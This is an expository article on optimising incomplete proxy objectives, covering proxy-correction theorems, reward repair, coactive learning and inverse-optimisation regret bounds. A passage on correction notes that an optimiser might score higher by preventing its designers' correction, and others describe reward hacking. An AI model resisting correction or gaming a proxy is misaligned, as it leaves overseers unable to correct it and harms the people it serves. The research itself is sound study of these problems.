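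In the feed, each attribute adds 1 to the true value per unit and uses 2sᵢ of the resource, so its sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.25 for revenue and engagement, the two attributes in the proxy, and 0.083 for diversity and well-being. Moving resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement therefore raises the true value. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four sensitivities are 0.1, so moving a little more resource gains nothing. At (7, 7, 1, 1) the sensitivity is 0.07 for revenue and engagement and 0.5 for diversity and well-being, so each unit of resource moved loses seven times as much true value as it gains. The proxy has to change, or the optimiser has to stop, when the sensitivities are equal.

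Diminishing returns and rising costs both make an attribute's sensitivity fall as the attribute grows. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that compactness holds if every sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows. The proposition also assumes that U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resource cost of raising an attribute never drops below some positive minimum.

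If sensitivities stay constant, an incomplete proxy may never do harm. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can be at most 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy includes only y. Each unit moved from x to y loses 1 and gains 2, however far the optimiser goes. If the proxy included only x, the optimiser would move units from y to x, and each would lose 2 and gain 1. The harm therefore depends on which attributes the proxy includes, as well as how many.

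### What repeated correction can guarantee

Suppose the designers review the feed at regular intervals. At each review they see the states so far, then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off.

By Proposition 3, without further assumptions, the decision-maker's best worst-case strategy is to switch the optimiser off immediately. The optimiser can always raise revenue, the proxy, by a tiny amount while cutting well-being by a huge amount. If it can do this arbitrarily fast, no review will come soon enough to prevent the harm.

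Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the optimiser is *efficient*, meaning that it cuts well-being only as far as needed to raise a named attribute. More exactly, no other feasible state has at least as high a proxy score while changing no attribute by more and at least one by less. They also assume that U is concave and C convex, so marginal returns never increase and marginal costs never fall.

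Theorem 3 then tells the designers which proxy to use. They should name the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities, and score them with the true objective while treating the others as constant:

proxy(s_J) = U(s_J, current values of the rest).

If those J sensitivities are strictly higher than all the others, there is a region around the current state in which any efficient rise in the proxy also raises the true value. In that region, resources can move from an unnamed attribute only to a named one, where they add more value. Trades between two named attributes that raise the proxy also raise the true value, because the proxy measures the value of both correctly.

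The safe region may be small, so the optimiser must not leave it between reviews. Proposition 4 sets a speed limit for this. If the optimiser moves slower than ε and the designers review it every δ units of time, every state within a distance εδ must lie inside the safe region. As long as this holds, each interval improves on the last.

In the example, suppose the optimiser covers one unit of distance per day. The true value peaks just before day 5, falls back to 16 on day 11 and reaches its lowest point on day 13. Designers who review the feed weekly would find the true value at about 19.5. This violates the speed limit because the true value is already falling, but it has fallen by only half a point. Designers who review the feed fortnightly would find no diversity or well-being left.

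This kind of correction can stop short of the best state. Suppose the feed has reached (3.46, 3.46, 3.46, 8), with a true value of 18.39, and the proxy can name only two attributes. Revenue, engagement and diversity are equally sensitive at this point, so whichever two the designers name, the optimiser may take resources from the third. If they name revenue and engagement, and the optimiser takes everything from diversity, the true value falls to 16.49. Improvement is therefore no longer guaranteed from this state, even though giving up some well-being could still raise the true value.

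The difficulty disappears if the optimiser can hold all the unnamed attributes constant. Every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in true value (Proposition 2), with no need for reviews. From (2, 2, 6, 6), raising revenue and engagement while holding the rest fixed reaches 19.48 and stops there. Proposition 5 combines this restriction with repeated correction. At each review, the designers name the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the optimiser trades between those two only:

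| Attributes named | Resulting state | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2, 2, 6, 6) | 16 |
| Revenue and diversity | (5.48, 2, 5.48, 6) | 18.95 |
| Engagement and well-being | (5.48, 4.47, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.90 |
| Revenue and engagement | (5, 5, 5.48, 4.47) | 19.95 |
| Diversity and well-being | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

A proxy that never includes more than two attributes thus reaches the best state for all four. The proposition states that this procedure converges to an optimum in general, but gives no rate. Its proof omits the case where the least sensitive attribute is already at its floor. That attribute cannot be cut further, so the procedure can stall while other useful trades remain. Choosing the attribute to cut only from those above their floor would avoid this. The problem cannot arise in the feed, because attributes there are extremely sensitive near zero.

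### What the designers have to know

The model assumes that the designers see every attribute and know the true objective exactly, but can put only a few attributes into the proxy. In the recommender example, however, they left out well-being because it is so hard to measure. Once well-being becomes the most sensitive attribute, Theorem 3 implies that they should include it in the proxy, which requires a measure they do not have. The results therefore fit attributes that are expensive to measure, such as those that need a survey, much better than attributes nobody can measure. Holding well-being constant is no easier. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is difficult to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

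Approximate knowledge may still be enough. Suppose the designers overestimate the sensitivity of revenue and engagement relative to the other two, and so stop the optimiser too late. The feed ends up worth 19.92 instead of 20 if they overestimate it by 20%, and 18.97 if they overestimate it by a factor of two. It ends up worse than it started only if they overestimate by more than a factor of seven. Small errors reduce the true value only slightly because it is nearly flat around its peak.

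Even when a proxy includes every attribute, it is still necessary to know the sensitivities. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* considers proxies that rise with all the attributes the true objective depends on, but trade them off differently. If the feasible states are bounded, optimising some proxy of this kind brings the true value to η or below if and only if a state on the *Pareto frontier*, where no attribute can rise unless another falls, has a true value of η or less. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent's proxy rewards both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but the agent ends up serving as many meals as possible with no satisfaction.

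In the feed example, a proxy that includes all four attributes but gives revenue a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1 leads to a state worth about 10.3. The proxy that left out two attributes but weighted the other two correctly did much better, at 14.14. The theorem proves only that such proxies exist, and weights this far off may be rare in practice. Still, including every attribute does not remove the need to correct the weights.

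The designers must also be able to intervene every time. In the model, the state stops changing as soon as they switch the optimiser off, and a new proxy takes effect at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their solution depends on the optimiser not hindering such changes. This is a strong assumption for a capable system, because an optimiser that can affect its designers may get a higher proxy score by preventing a correction than by accepting one. *Fragility of Value* raises the same concern and suggests designs that do not fully maximise anything, because such designs might be easier to redirect.

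A correction can come too late even if nobody resists it. In the model, the feed can return from (7, 7, 1, 1) to (5, 5, 5, 5) once the proxy includes diversity and well-being, so the harm from a late review is limited to the value lost in the meantime. But in a real community, members who have left may not come back. If losses are irreversible, the designers need to correct the proxy before true value peaks, so they need a warning sign that appears before true value starts to fall.

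### Learning the correction from comparisons

People can often tell which of two results they prefer without being able to say how sensitive they are to any attribute. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* builds a correction from such answers. It writes the true reward for each step as the hand-written proxy plus an unknown correction, and a neural network learns the correction. Each round has four steps:

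1. Train a policy to maximise the current corrected proxy.
2. Record what this policy does and what a reference policy does.
3. Ask the decision-maker to choose between pairs of these records.
4. Refit the correction to all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry model.

Many different corrections would fit the same answers, so the method adds two penalties. The first keeps the correction close to zero on pairs that the original proxy already ranked correctly. The second discourages raising the preferred record's score on pairs the proxy ranked wrongly, so the network tends to lower the rejected record's score instead. The second penalty suits a proxy that overrates bad behaviour, which the paper argues is the usual kind of error. Both penalties fade over the rounds, so they don't permanently prevent other corrections.

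In one test problem, which closely matches the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a simulated government sets pandemic restrictions using a proxy that omits the political damage lockdowns cause. A policy that maximises this proxy keeps restrictions high even when infections are low. If the strictness of the lockdown can be inferred from the recorded states and actions, the correction can learn to account for the political damage without anyone adding it to the proxy explicitly, but it could not learn about damage that left no trace in the records.

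The other tests involved insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a small grid in which an agent waters tomatoes. In all four tests, the repaired proxy produced a better policy than the reference policy. Within the number of comparisons tested, the method did at least as well as both learning a reward from scratch and other ways of repairing the proxy. The results averaged only three training runs per method, and a simulated decision-maker gave all the answers. In the insulin problem, the repaired proxy was good enough for the amount of optimisation used during the repair, but training on it for longer eventually made the policy worse.

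The paper proves that if the trained policy stays the same from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then, the correction agrees with every comparison between the two policies, so training could not still produce a worse one. This result assumes error-free answers about all pairs of possible records, with each record judged by how far its decisions fall short of the best ones. The experiments used noisy answers based on total reward, so the proof doesn't strictly cover them. A variant that explores more has total regret of order √T over T rounds if the true value is a weighted sum of known features.

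### Estimating sensitivities from measurements

If the true objective can return a number for any option, even an unexplained one, an algorithm can estimate how strongly it responds to each part of the proxy. Jiang, Adigun and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Black-box Metrics with Adaptive Surrogates*, did this for models that classify or rank items. Their true objective is a metric M, where lower is better, computed for example on a small set of examples with trustworthy labels. The proxies are K *surrogate losses*, such as the average error penalty on positive examples and the one on negative examples. An optimiser can minimise each of these easily, but nobody knows how to combine them. Jiang and colleagues write

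M(θ) = ψ(ℓ₁(θ), …, ℓ_K(θ)) + ε(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ₁ to ℓ_K are the losses. The function ψ is unknown, but never falls when a loss rises. The remainder ε is the part of the metric that the losses cannot explain.

The algorithm begins each round by making many small random changes to the model's parameters and recording how the losses and the metric change. A linear fit then estimates how much the metric responds to each loss. This estimate is the counterpart of ∂U/∂s in the definition of sensitivity.

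The algorithm then sets a target for each loss by subtracting the step size times the estimated response from the current loss, so it aims for a larger reduction in the loss that matters more for the metric. For example, if the losses on positives and negatives are 0.9 and 0.2, the estimated responses are 0.5 and 0.1, and the step size is 0.2, the targets are 0.8 and 0.18.

Finally, the algorithm looks for a model that meets these targets, minimising

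Σ max(0, ℓ_k(θ) − target_k)².

Only losses above their targets count, because a loss below its target cannot make ψ worse. This step, called a projection, handles the resource constraint by finding which combinations of losses a model can achieve. The algorithm then probes again from the new model, so the relative weight of each loss changes as training proceeds.

Jiang and colleagues prove that this process approaches a *stationary point*, where no small change to the model would improve ψ to a first approximation. Leaving out constants, the smallest expected squared slope over T rounds is at most of order

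1/√T + √κ + κ^(1/4),

where κ bounds the expected squared error of the estimated responses. More rounds shrink only the first term. For one of their two ways of probing, κ is itself of order K/m + K²ε̄, where m is the number of probes per round and ε̄ is the largest possible size of the remainder. More probes shrink K/m, but nothing shrinks the part with ε̄ except better losses. The algorithm can therefore learn how to weight the surrogates it has, while an attribute that none of them reflects still limits the result. A stationary point may also be only a local optimum, unlike the optimum in Proposition 5.

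The experiments closest to the problem of an unknown objective used training labels that were only stand-ins for the true ones. In a census dataset, the task was to predict whether a person was female, and the training label was whether the record listed the person as a wife. In a business dataset, the task was to decide whether two descriptions referred to the same business, and the training label was whether they had the same phone number. A smaller validation set had the true labels. A further test used simulated data with 10% positives and a metric that rewards accuracy on both classes. Lower is better throughout:

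| Task | Logistic regression | Shifted threshold | Adaptive surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, two-class metric | 1.000 | 0.848 | 0.803 |
| Census, error rate | 0.333 | 0.322 | 0.314 |
| Business, error rate | 0.340 | 0.251 | 0.256 or 0.236 |

The shifted threshold is a simple correction that keeps the logistic regression model and uses the validation set to adjust only the score above which the model predicts a positive. On the business data, this alone achieved most of the improvement. The adaptive method did slightly worse than the shifted threshold with the convex losses that the theory requires (0.256), and better only with a non-convex loss that the theory does not cover (0.236). Jiang and colleagues call the proxy-label results mixed, and recommend the shifted threshold as a standard comparison for any method of this kind.

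When the formula for the metric was known, the adaptive method did about as well as methods designed around it. On four datasets, it scored within 0.003 of the best competitor on a fairness-related accuracy measure, even though it could only query the measure. In a ranking task on breast-cancer data, where higher is better, it scored 0.546 on the training data and logistic regression scored 0.480. On new data, the scores were 0.480 and 0.472. Most of the apparent gain came from fitting the particular examples used to measure success, which is a mild case of optimising a proxy.

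These experiments ran for 250 rounds with 1,000 random changes per round, so each needed at least 250,000 evaluations of the metric. This is easy when a computer can score every model against the same labelled examples, but infeasible when each evaluation means surveying a platform's users about their well-being. A linear fit with K unknown responses needs at least K measured changes even without noise, so a team with four surrogates could in principle manage with four per round. Real surveys are noisy, so the team would need many more changes or a better way to choose each question.

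## Choosing what to ask, and the convergence each kind of answer guarantees

People find it hard to give consistent numbers in a well-being survey. They find it easier to improve an option, say which of two options is better, or make their own decisions while the optimiser observes. Each of these kinds of answer supports a guarantee on how fast the optimiser's offers approach the best ones, even though none gives a value of the true objective.

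### Corrections

The trip planner learned from corrections to its top-ranked option, a procedure that Shivaswamy and Joachims call *coactive learning*. To see why its update rule works, write φₜ for the features of the option offered in round t, φ̄ₜ for those of the option returned, and w* for the true weights, so that an option's true value is w*·φ. The weights start at zero and change by

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + φ̄ₜ − φₜ.

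The traveller is *α-informative* if

w*·φ̄ₜ − w*·φₜ ≥ α × regretₜ − ξₜ.

When the slack ξₜ is zero, the inequality is the earlier condition that each answer closes a fraction α of the gap. Otherwise, ξₜ measures how far the answer falls short of that condition. With enough slack, any answer satisfies the inequality, even one worse than the offer.

The earlier bound on average regret follows in four steps:

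1. Squaring the update gives ‖wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖wₜ‖² + 2wₜ·(φ̄ₜ − φₜ) + ‖φ̄ₜ − φₜ‖². The middle term is never positive, because the offer had the highest score under wₜ. The last term is at most 4R², because no feature vector is longer than R. After T rounds, the length of the weight vector is therefore at most 2R√T.
2. The final weights are the sum of all the feature differences, so multiplying them by w* gives the total true value that the corrections added.
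3. The product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so this total is at most 2R‖w*‖√T.
4. The total is also at least α times the total regret, minus the total slack. Rearranging and dividing by T gives

average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T) + (average slack)/α.

Useful corrections all push the weights in the true direction. If the offers stayed bad, the weight vector would grow in proportion to T, but step 1 shows that it can grow no faster than √T. The improvements and the regret must therefore shrink on average.

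Suppose R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, so true values lie between −1 and 1 and regret is at most 2 per round. If α is 0.5 and there is no slack, average regret after 1,600 rounds is at most 2/(0.5 × 40) = 0.1. An average slack of 0.02 would add 0.04 to this bound.

The planner never receives a numerical value of the true objective, and α and the slack appear only in the analysis, so the planner runs the same way whether the traveller is careful or careless.

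The bound is useless for a traveller who accepts mediocre trips to avoid searching. If the traveller returns the offer unchanged, the weights don't change either. The slack in that round is α times the regret, so the bound reduces to regret being at most itself plus another term. A planner that treats an unchanged offer as approval can therefore stop learning while its offers are still poor.

A busy service may prefer to collect k corrections before each update, which multiplies the first term of the bound by √k. With k = 100, the bound after 1,600 rounds rises from 0.1 to 1, and getting back to 0.1 takes 160,000 rounds, which is still 1,600 updates. In the worst case, all the travellers in a batch correct the same mistake, so 99 of the 100 answers add nothing.

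Shivaswamy and Joachims tested the method with simulated users. In a web-search task, the user went down the results to find five pages that would close at least a fraction α of the gap if moved to the top. The regret bound for α = 0.1 is ten times the bound for α = 1, but the measured regret differed far less, because a user who has to close only a tenth of the gap often closes much more. In a film recommendation task with about 3,000 films, regret fell substantially within tens of rounds even with a moderate α.

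They also generated answers from real relevance labels and film ratings, which no set of weights fits exactly. With these answers, regret levelled off above zero, as the slack term predicts. It was lower than the regret of a ranking support vector machine, a standard method that they retrained whenever the data had grown by 10%. On the web-search data, the simple update took about 30 minutes and the support vector machine about 20 hours.

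### The decision-maker's own best choices

Finding a better option takes effort, but people often choose the best option they can anyway, for their own purposes. In *online inverse optimisation*, the optimiser recommends an option from each new list, then sees which one the decision-maker chose from it. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical resident who proposes a treatment for each patient, then sees which one the senior doctor picks without hearing why.

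This is coactive learning with α = 1, so the proof above applies and total regret is at most 2R‖w*‖√T. *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization* obtained a bound of the same order by a similar method. Average regret goes to zero, but the total can keep growing for as long as the resident works.

The order √T is the best possible only if new features keep appearing, as in the worst case that Shivaswamy and Joachims constructed. A doctor who weighs ten attributes will eventually show the resident how all ten matter. By 2021, Gollapudi and colleagues had reduced total regret to order d log T, where d is the number of features, but their method slowed as the number of past choices grew. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) achieved the same order with a fixed amount of work per round.

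*Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (Sakaue, 2026) describes a simpler method that is close to the trip planner's. The method adds up the same feature differences, then multiplies the sum by the inverse of a matrix that records which directions past differences have covered. This reduces the influence of directions that have come up many times.

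Further papers in 2026 removed T from the bound. They build on a simple geometric argument. Let p be the current estimate of the weights, and let v be the direction in feature space from the recommended option to the chosen one. The recommended option was the best under p, so p·v ≤ 0. The chosen option was at least as good under the true weights w*, so w*·v ≥ 0. The true weights therefore lie at least as far along v as the estimate does, so the estimate should move in that direction.

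The remaining question is how far to move. The method of Cai and colleagues keeps a matrix H that starts as the identity and grows in each direction v that an answer reveals. The estimate takes long steps in new directions and short ones in familiar directions. Let rₜ be the distance along v by which the estimate falls short of the true weights, and let sₜ² = v·H⁻¹v, which is close to 1 for a new direction and close to 0 for a familiar one. With a suitable step size η, the squared distance from the estimate to the true weights, measured using H, changes in each round by at most

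−η rₜ + η² sₜ².

This squared distance can't fall below zero, so the sum of the rₜ is at most (initial squared distance)/η + η Σ sₜ². The total regret is at most twice the sum of the rₜ if no option's feature vector is longer than 1.

The bound on total regret now depends on Σ sₜ². With a single feature and the older updates, sₜ² shrinks like 1/t, so the sum grows like log T. Cai and colleagues divide each addition to H by sₜ, which makes H grow faster in familiar directions. With a single feature, sₜ² then shrinks like 1/t², and the sum stays bounded as T grows. With the best step size, total regret is at most about 21d if the feature vectors and the weight vector all have length at most 1.

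Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, was the first to reach order √d. That method makes random choices, its constant is about two million, and its running time has no known polynomial limit. Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, then proved that a deterministic method with polynomial running time has

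total regret ≤ 12.75√d

after any number of rounds. Their method makes much larger additions to H, but deletes each one once the estimate has moved a set distance from where the method made it. Without the deletions, these large additions would bring the estimate to a halt. If there are ten or more features and every answer points in the same direction, the estimate might never reach the true weights.

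No method can have a worst-case total below √d. Suppose each of the first d rounds offers two options that differ only in a feature that has not come up before. The learner can only guess, so on average half its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess adds 2/√d to the total, so the expected total is √d. The result of Gupta and colleagues is therefore within a factor of 13 of the best possible. The result is very new. An automated system built on the Gemini 4 model found the proof. Gupta and colleagues then checked it, and they provide a formal verification in the proof language Lean.

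### What the new bound means for corrections

The proof of Gupta and colleagues only requires the person's choice to be at least as good as the recommendation, not the best option. This is true of any correction from an α-informative traveller with no slack. Each correction improves on the recommendation by at least α times the recommendation's regret, so the total regret relative to the best option is at most 12.75√d/α.

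This improves on the simple update after about 41 rounds per feature, whatever the value of α. With ten features and α = 0.5, the bound on average regret after 1,600 rounds is 0.05 instead of 0.1. After 160,000 rounds, it is 0.0005 instead of 0.01. Halving the target for average regret now doubles the number of rounds needed instead of quadrupling it. For the trip planner with three features, guaranteeing an average regret of at most 1 takes 335 rounds instead of 918.

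The total is finite, but the mistakes can come at any time. With ten features, the bound of about 40 allows 20 of the worst possible recommendations, which each add 2 to the total. A resident who has matched the senior doctor for years might still make a bad recommendation when a patient's case depends on an attribute that never mattered before.

The resident's estimate may also stay far from the true weights, as the trip planner's did. Doubling every weight doesn't change any of the doctor's choices, so they can reveal at most the direction of w*. If the treatments within each list all cost the same, the choices don't show how much the doctor cares about cost.

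### Choices that are not the best

A senior doctor sometimes chooses badly. If the doctor's choice is still at least as good as the resident's proposal, the same bound of 12.75√d holds for regret measured against what the doctor actually did.

A choice that is worse than the recommendation is harder to handle, because it moves the estimate the wrong way. Cai and colleagues let C be the total amount by which such answers violate the condition that the true weights lie ahead of the estimate. They obtain a bound of order d + C, but need to know an upper limit on C in advance. Gupta and colleagues report that their automated system also proved a bound of order √d + C without needing such a limit, but they chose not to develop this result.

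Another way to measure the errors is by D, the total by which the person's choices fall short of the best available. Sakaue (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, bounds regret relative to the actual choices by a constant times

√d + d^(1/4) × √D.

If the doctor's choices fall short of the best by 0.1 per patient, D grows in proportion to the number of patients but √D grows more slowly, so the average of this regret per patient goes to zero. The resident is therefore guaranteed to eventually do about as well as the doctor on average, which may be 0.1 below the best, but not to surpass the doctor.

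For some kinds of list, contradictions among the answers can reveal errors. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies lists with a property called M-convexity, such as all the ways of picking five items from a catalogue. Its method monitors a graph of what past choices imply, and the total regret is of order (C + 1) d log d, where C now counts the wrong answers. The method doesn't require C in advance.

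### Comparisons of nearby options

A comparison takes less effort than a correction, because the planner supplies both options. Suppose the planner is now adjusting two settings that vary continuously, such as the daily budget and the hours of sightseeing. It can find out which way to move them as follows:

1. Pick a random direction from the current settings.
2. Show the traveller two plans, one a short distance in that direction and the other the same distance in the opposite direction.
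3. Move the settings a small step towards the plan the traveller prefers.

If the traveller always picks the better plan and the two plans are close enough, the step is always within 90 degrees of the direction in which the true value rises fastest. The sideways parts of the steps cancel on average. The uphill part averages 0.64 of the step's length with two settings but about 0.08 with a hundred, so each comparison makes less progress when there are more settings to adjust.

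People do not always pick the better of two similar plans. Saha, Koren and Mansour (2022), in *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences*, describe these errors with a *transfer function* ρ. If one plan is worth x more than the other, then

P(better plan) − P(worse plan) = ρ(x).

The behaviour of ρ for small differences matters most. There, ρ(x) is roughly c × xᵖ for some constant c and power p. A traveller who never errs has p = 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ρ(x) is close to x/2 for small x, so p = 1. With p = 2, halving the difference in value reduces the preference for the better plan to a quarter. Saha and colleagues showed that for any p ≥ 1 the average step still points straight uphill, but its length is proportional to the slope raised to the power p. The steps therefore carry less information as the settings approach the best ones.

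For example, suppose the true value rises by 1 per unit in the best direction, the two plans lie 0.1 units on either side of the current settings, and the traveller follows the Bradley–Terry model. The plans differ in value by at most 0.2, so the traveller picks the better one with probability at most 0.55. The uphill part of the step then averages 0.05 of its length instead of 0.64.

The planner can reduce this noise by comparing plans in a batch of many random directions from the same settings and averaging the resulting steps. The average uphill part stays at 0.05, while the random part shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of comparisons and falls to 0.05 after about 400. None of these questions depends on the answer to another, so 400 people with the same preferences could answer them at the same time. This reduces the number of rounds, though not necessarily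 the number of questions.

Placing the plans further apart also reduces the number of comparisons needed. At ten times the distance, the average uphill part would be about 0.4, and about five comparisons would replace 400. But the slope might change over that distance, and the decision-maker could then prefer a plan even though a small step towards it would make things worse.

### How fast comparisons converge

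Saha and colleagues state their results for minimising a convex function, which is the same as maximising a concave one, whose graph curves downwards like a hill. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best value is:

| Power p of the transfer function | Smooth, concave objective | Smooth, strongly concave objective |
|---|---|---|
| Any p ≥ 1 | ε^(−4p) | ε^(−2p) |
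| p = 1 (Bradley–Terry) | ε^(−4) | ε^(−2) |
| p = 2 | ε^(−8) | ε^(−4) |

A smooth objective is one whose slope can't change too abruptly, and a strongly concave one curves downwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere. Under the Bradley–Terry model, halving ε takes 16 times as many comparisons if the objective is concave and 4 times as many if it is strongly concave. With p = 2, those factors rise to 256 and 16.

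A rough calculation explains these powers. Let g be the slope at the current settings. The distance between the two plans must be at most proportional to g, or the curvature could outweigh the slope. Their values then differ by about g², so ρ is about g^(2p), and detecting a preference that weak takes about 1/g^(4p) answers. If the objective is strongly concave, the slope at a point ε below the maximum is at least of order √ε, so about ε^(−2p) answers are enough. Without strong concavity, the slope there may be only of order ε, and the number of answers needed may rise to about ε^(−4p).

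The planner doesn't need to know the whole transfer function, but the method's settings depend on p, c, and the range of differences over which the approximation holds. The assumption fails for someone who can't perceive small differences at all, because ρ is then zero below some threshold and no power p describes it. In that case, the planner can learn only from plans that differ enough for the person to notice.

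Noise is much less costly if the error rate doesn't depend on how close the options are. Sakaue's paper on small-loss regret covers a case in which the planner states what it thinks a trip is worth, the traveller replies "too high" or "too low", and each reply is wrong with the same probability q, below one half. The total error over all rounds is then at most of order

√d / (1 − 2q)²,

and no method can improve on this order. Compared with error-free replies, a 10% error rate multiplies the bound by about 1.6 and a 40% error rate by 25, but neither makes it grow with the number of rounds. Real errors seem more likely to follow Saha and colleagues' pattern, since someone who would pay €300 for a trip will be much less sure about an estimate of €299 than one of €900.

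### What is lost without an observed objective

Cai and colleagues considered what would happen, for the quantities rₜ, if the senior doctor also reported after each patient exactly how far the resident's estimate fell short. They showed that the best possible worst-case total would be √d times the length of the longest possible weight vector. Gupta and colleagues guarantee a total at most 6.4 times as large without these reports, so lacking the numbers increases the worst-case total by at most a constant factor. In the worst case, each loss comes from a new feature, and a number reported after the guess can't improve it.

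Noisy ratings can even be worse than choices. Sakaue and colleagues contrast their setting with *stochastic linear bandits*, where the learner receives a noisy rating of each option it recommends. With such ratings, no method can guarantee a total regret below order d√T, whereas a learner that sees the person's best choices can keep the total below 12.75√d, however large T is. The comparison favours choices because it assumes that they are free of error and the ratings are not. Even so, a best choice gives information about every option on the list, whereas a rating covers only the option rated.

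For comparisons, the loss depends on the transfer function. Saha and colleagues report that Jamieson and colleagues (2012) found comparisons strictly less efficient than noisy evaluations of smooth, strongly convex objectives when p exceeds 1. Saha and colleagues regard the two kinds of feedback as equivalent at p = 1, which includes the Bradley–Terry model. An organisation whose users answer roughly as that model predicts therefore gains little in convergence rate by asking for noisy scores instead of preferences.

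A clearer loss is that the optimiser may not know which of its offers was best. Suppose the decision-maker can point out the direction of steepest improvement at each step, but not how steep it is. Cai and colleagues show that the average shortfall after T steps is then at most 11dLR/T, where d is the number of settings, L is the steepest possible slope and R is an upper limit on the distance from the starting point to the best one. With ten settings and L = R = 1, this guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.01 after 11,000 steps. Other methods need only on the order of d ln(LR/ε) steps to produce at least one point with a shortfall of at most ε, which is about 46 steps for ε = 0.01, before constants. But Cai and colleagues point out that identifying that point requires knowing the objective's values.

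Reliable comparisons could replace the values here. If the decision-maker never errs, 45 further comparisons are enough to find the best of 46 points, by comparing each point with the best so far. With noisy answers, points of nearly equal value take longer to tell apart, though confusing them does little harm. It may therefore be worth using some kinds of answer to generate good options and others to pick the best.

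### Choosing between the kinds of answer

| Answer | Assumptions | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, with the simple update | True value is a weighted sum of known features; each answer closes a fraction α of the gap | Average regret ≤ 2R‖w*‖/(α√T), however many features there are | The person accepts a poor offer or makes only a trivial improvement |
| Correction, with the method of Gupta and colleagues | As above, with d features | Total regret ≤ 12.75√d × R‖w*‖/α after any number of rounds | A feature that has never mattered before becomes decisive |
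| The person's own best choice | As above, with α = 1 | Total regret ≤ 12.75√d × R‖w*‖ after any number of rounds | The person chose from a different list, or for a reason the features don't capture |
| Comparison of nearby options | True objective is smooth and concave; preferences follow a transfer function of power p | Within ε of the best after about ε^(−4p) comparisons, or ε^(−2p) if strongly concave | The person can't tell similar options apart |
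| "Too high" or "too low" | True value is a weighted sum of known features; every reply has the same error rate q | Total error of order √d/(1 − 2q)² | Replies become less reliable as the estimates improve |

If the optimiser has a record of both the options people had and the one they chose, observing their decisions is the natural place to start, because it requires nothing extra of them. The main risk is that the recorded options differ from the ones people actually had. For example, if a traveller books a coach because the trains are full, a planner that still lists the trains as available would wrongly record a preference for coaches.

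Corrections suit tasks in which people can easily find or make a better option, such as reordering search results or editing a translation, while comparisons suit tasks in which people can recognise one but not produce it. The rates for comparisons assume a concave objective over continuous settings, so they don't carry over directly to regret in language-model training, where the options are texts.

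All these guarantees concern long runs of answers. A traveller planning one holiday will answer perhaps ten questions, far fewer than the 335 rounds in the best bound for the three-feature planner. With so few answers, choosing each question for its expected benefit matters more than having the best rate of convergence.

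## Searching when outcomes can be measured but their value cannot

A patient choosing a cancer treatment cares about how well it works, its side effects and its cost. A simulator can estimate all three for any treatment, though each run takes a long time. Only the patient knows how much extra efficacy would make up for a side effect. Astudillo and Frazier (2019), in *Multi-attribute Bayesian optimization with interactive preference learning*, use this example to introduce a common problem, which is to find the design x that maximises

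g(f(x)).

Here f(x) is the list of measurable outcomes of design x, and g is the decision-maker's *utility function*, which assigns a true value to each list of outcomes. Measuring f is slow or expensive, and g is unknown, so the optimiser has to learn about f from a few experiments and about g from a few questions to the decision-maker.

### What one question is worth

Suppose three designs have outcomes (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7). A design's true value is a weighted average of its two outcomes, and the weight on the first is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1.

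| Design | Value if the weight is 0.9 | Value if the weight is 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 10) | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| (7, 7) | 7 | 7 | 7 |

If the optimiser asks nothing, it should offer (7, 7), which yields 7. Suppose instead that it first asks whether the decision-maker prefers (10, 0) to (7, 7). If the answer is yes, the weight is 0.9 and it offers (10, 0); if no, the weight is 0.1 and it offers (0, 10). Either way the decision-maker gets 9, so the question is worth 2.

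Wrong answers quickly reduce the value of the question. If the answer is wrong with probability e, acting on it yields 9 − 8e on average. A 10% error rate lowers the question's value from 2 to 1.2. At 25% the question has no value, because acting on the answer is no better than offering (7, 7).

A question can reveal a lot about the decision-maker and still have no value, if the answer wouldn't change which design the optimiser offers. If a fourth design scored (9.5, 9.5), the same question would still reveal the weight, but the optimiser would offer that design whatever the answer.

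### Alternating experiments and questions

*Bayesian optimisation* searches for a good design using few experiments. It fits a probabilistic model to the results so far, usually a *Gaussian process*, which predicts the result of every untested design with a margin of uncertainty. A scoring rule, the *acquisition function*, is then used to choose the next experiment. One common rule is *expected improvement*, the average amount by which a design would beat the best one so far, counting a worse result as zero. If the best result so far is 7 and an untested design is equally likely to give 3 or 10, its expected improvement is 1.5, even though its average result is 6.5.

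The standard method needs one number per design, but these experiments return several. The decision-maker could write down a formula that combines them, but in *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) note that people often can't. The optimiser could map the whole Pareto frontier and let the decision-maker pick a point on it, but it would run experiments on trade-offs they would never accept. Or it could ask for comparisons of tested designs and model the preferences directly as a function of the design settings, but new questions would have to wait for new experiments.

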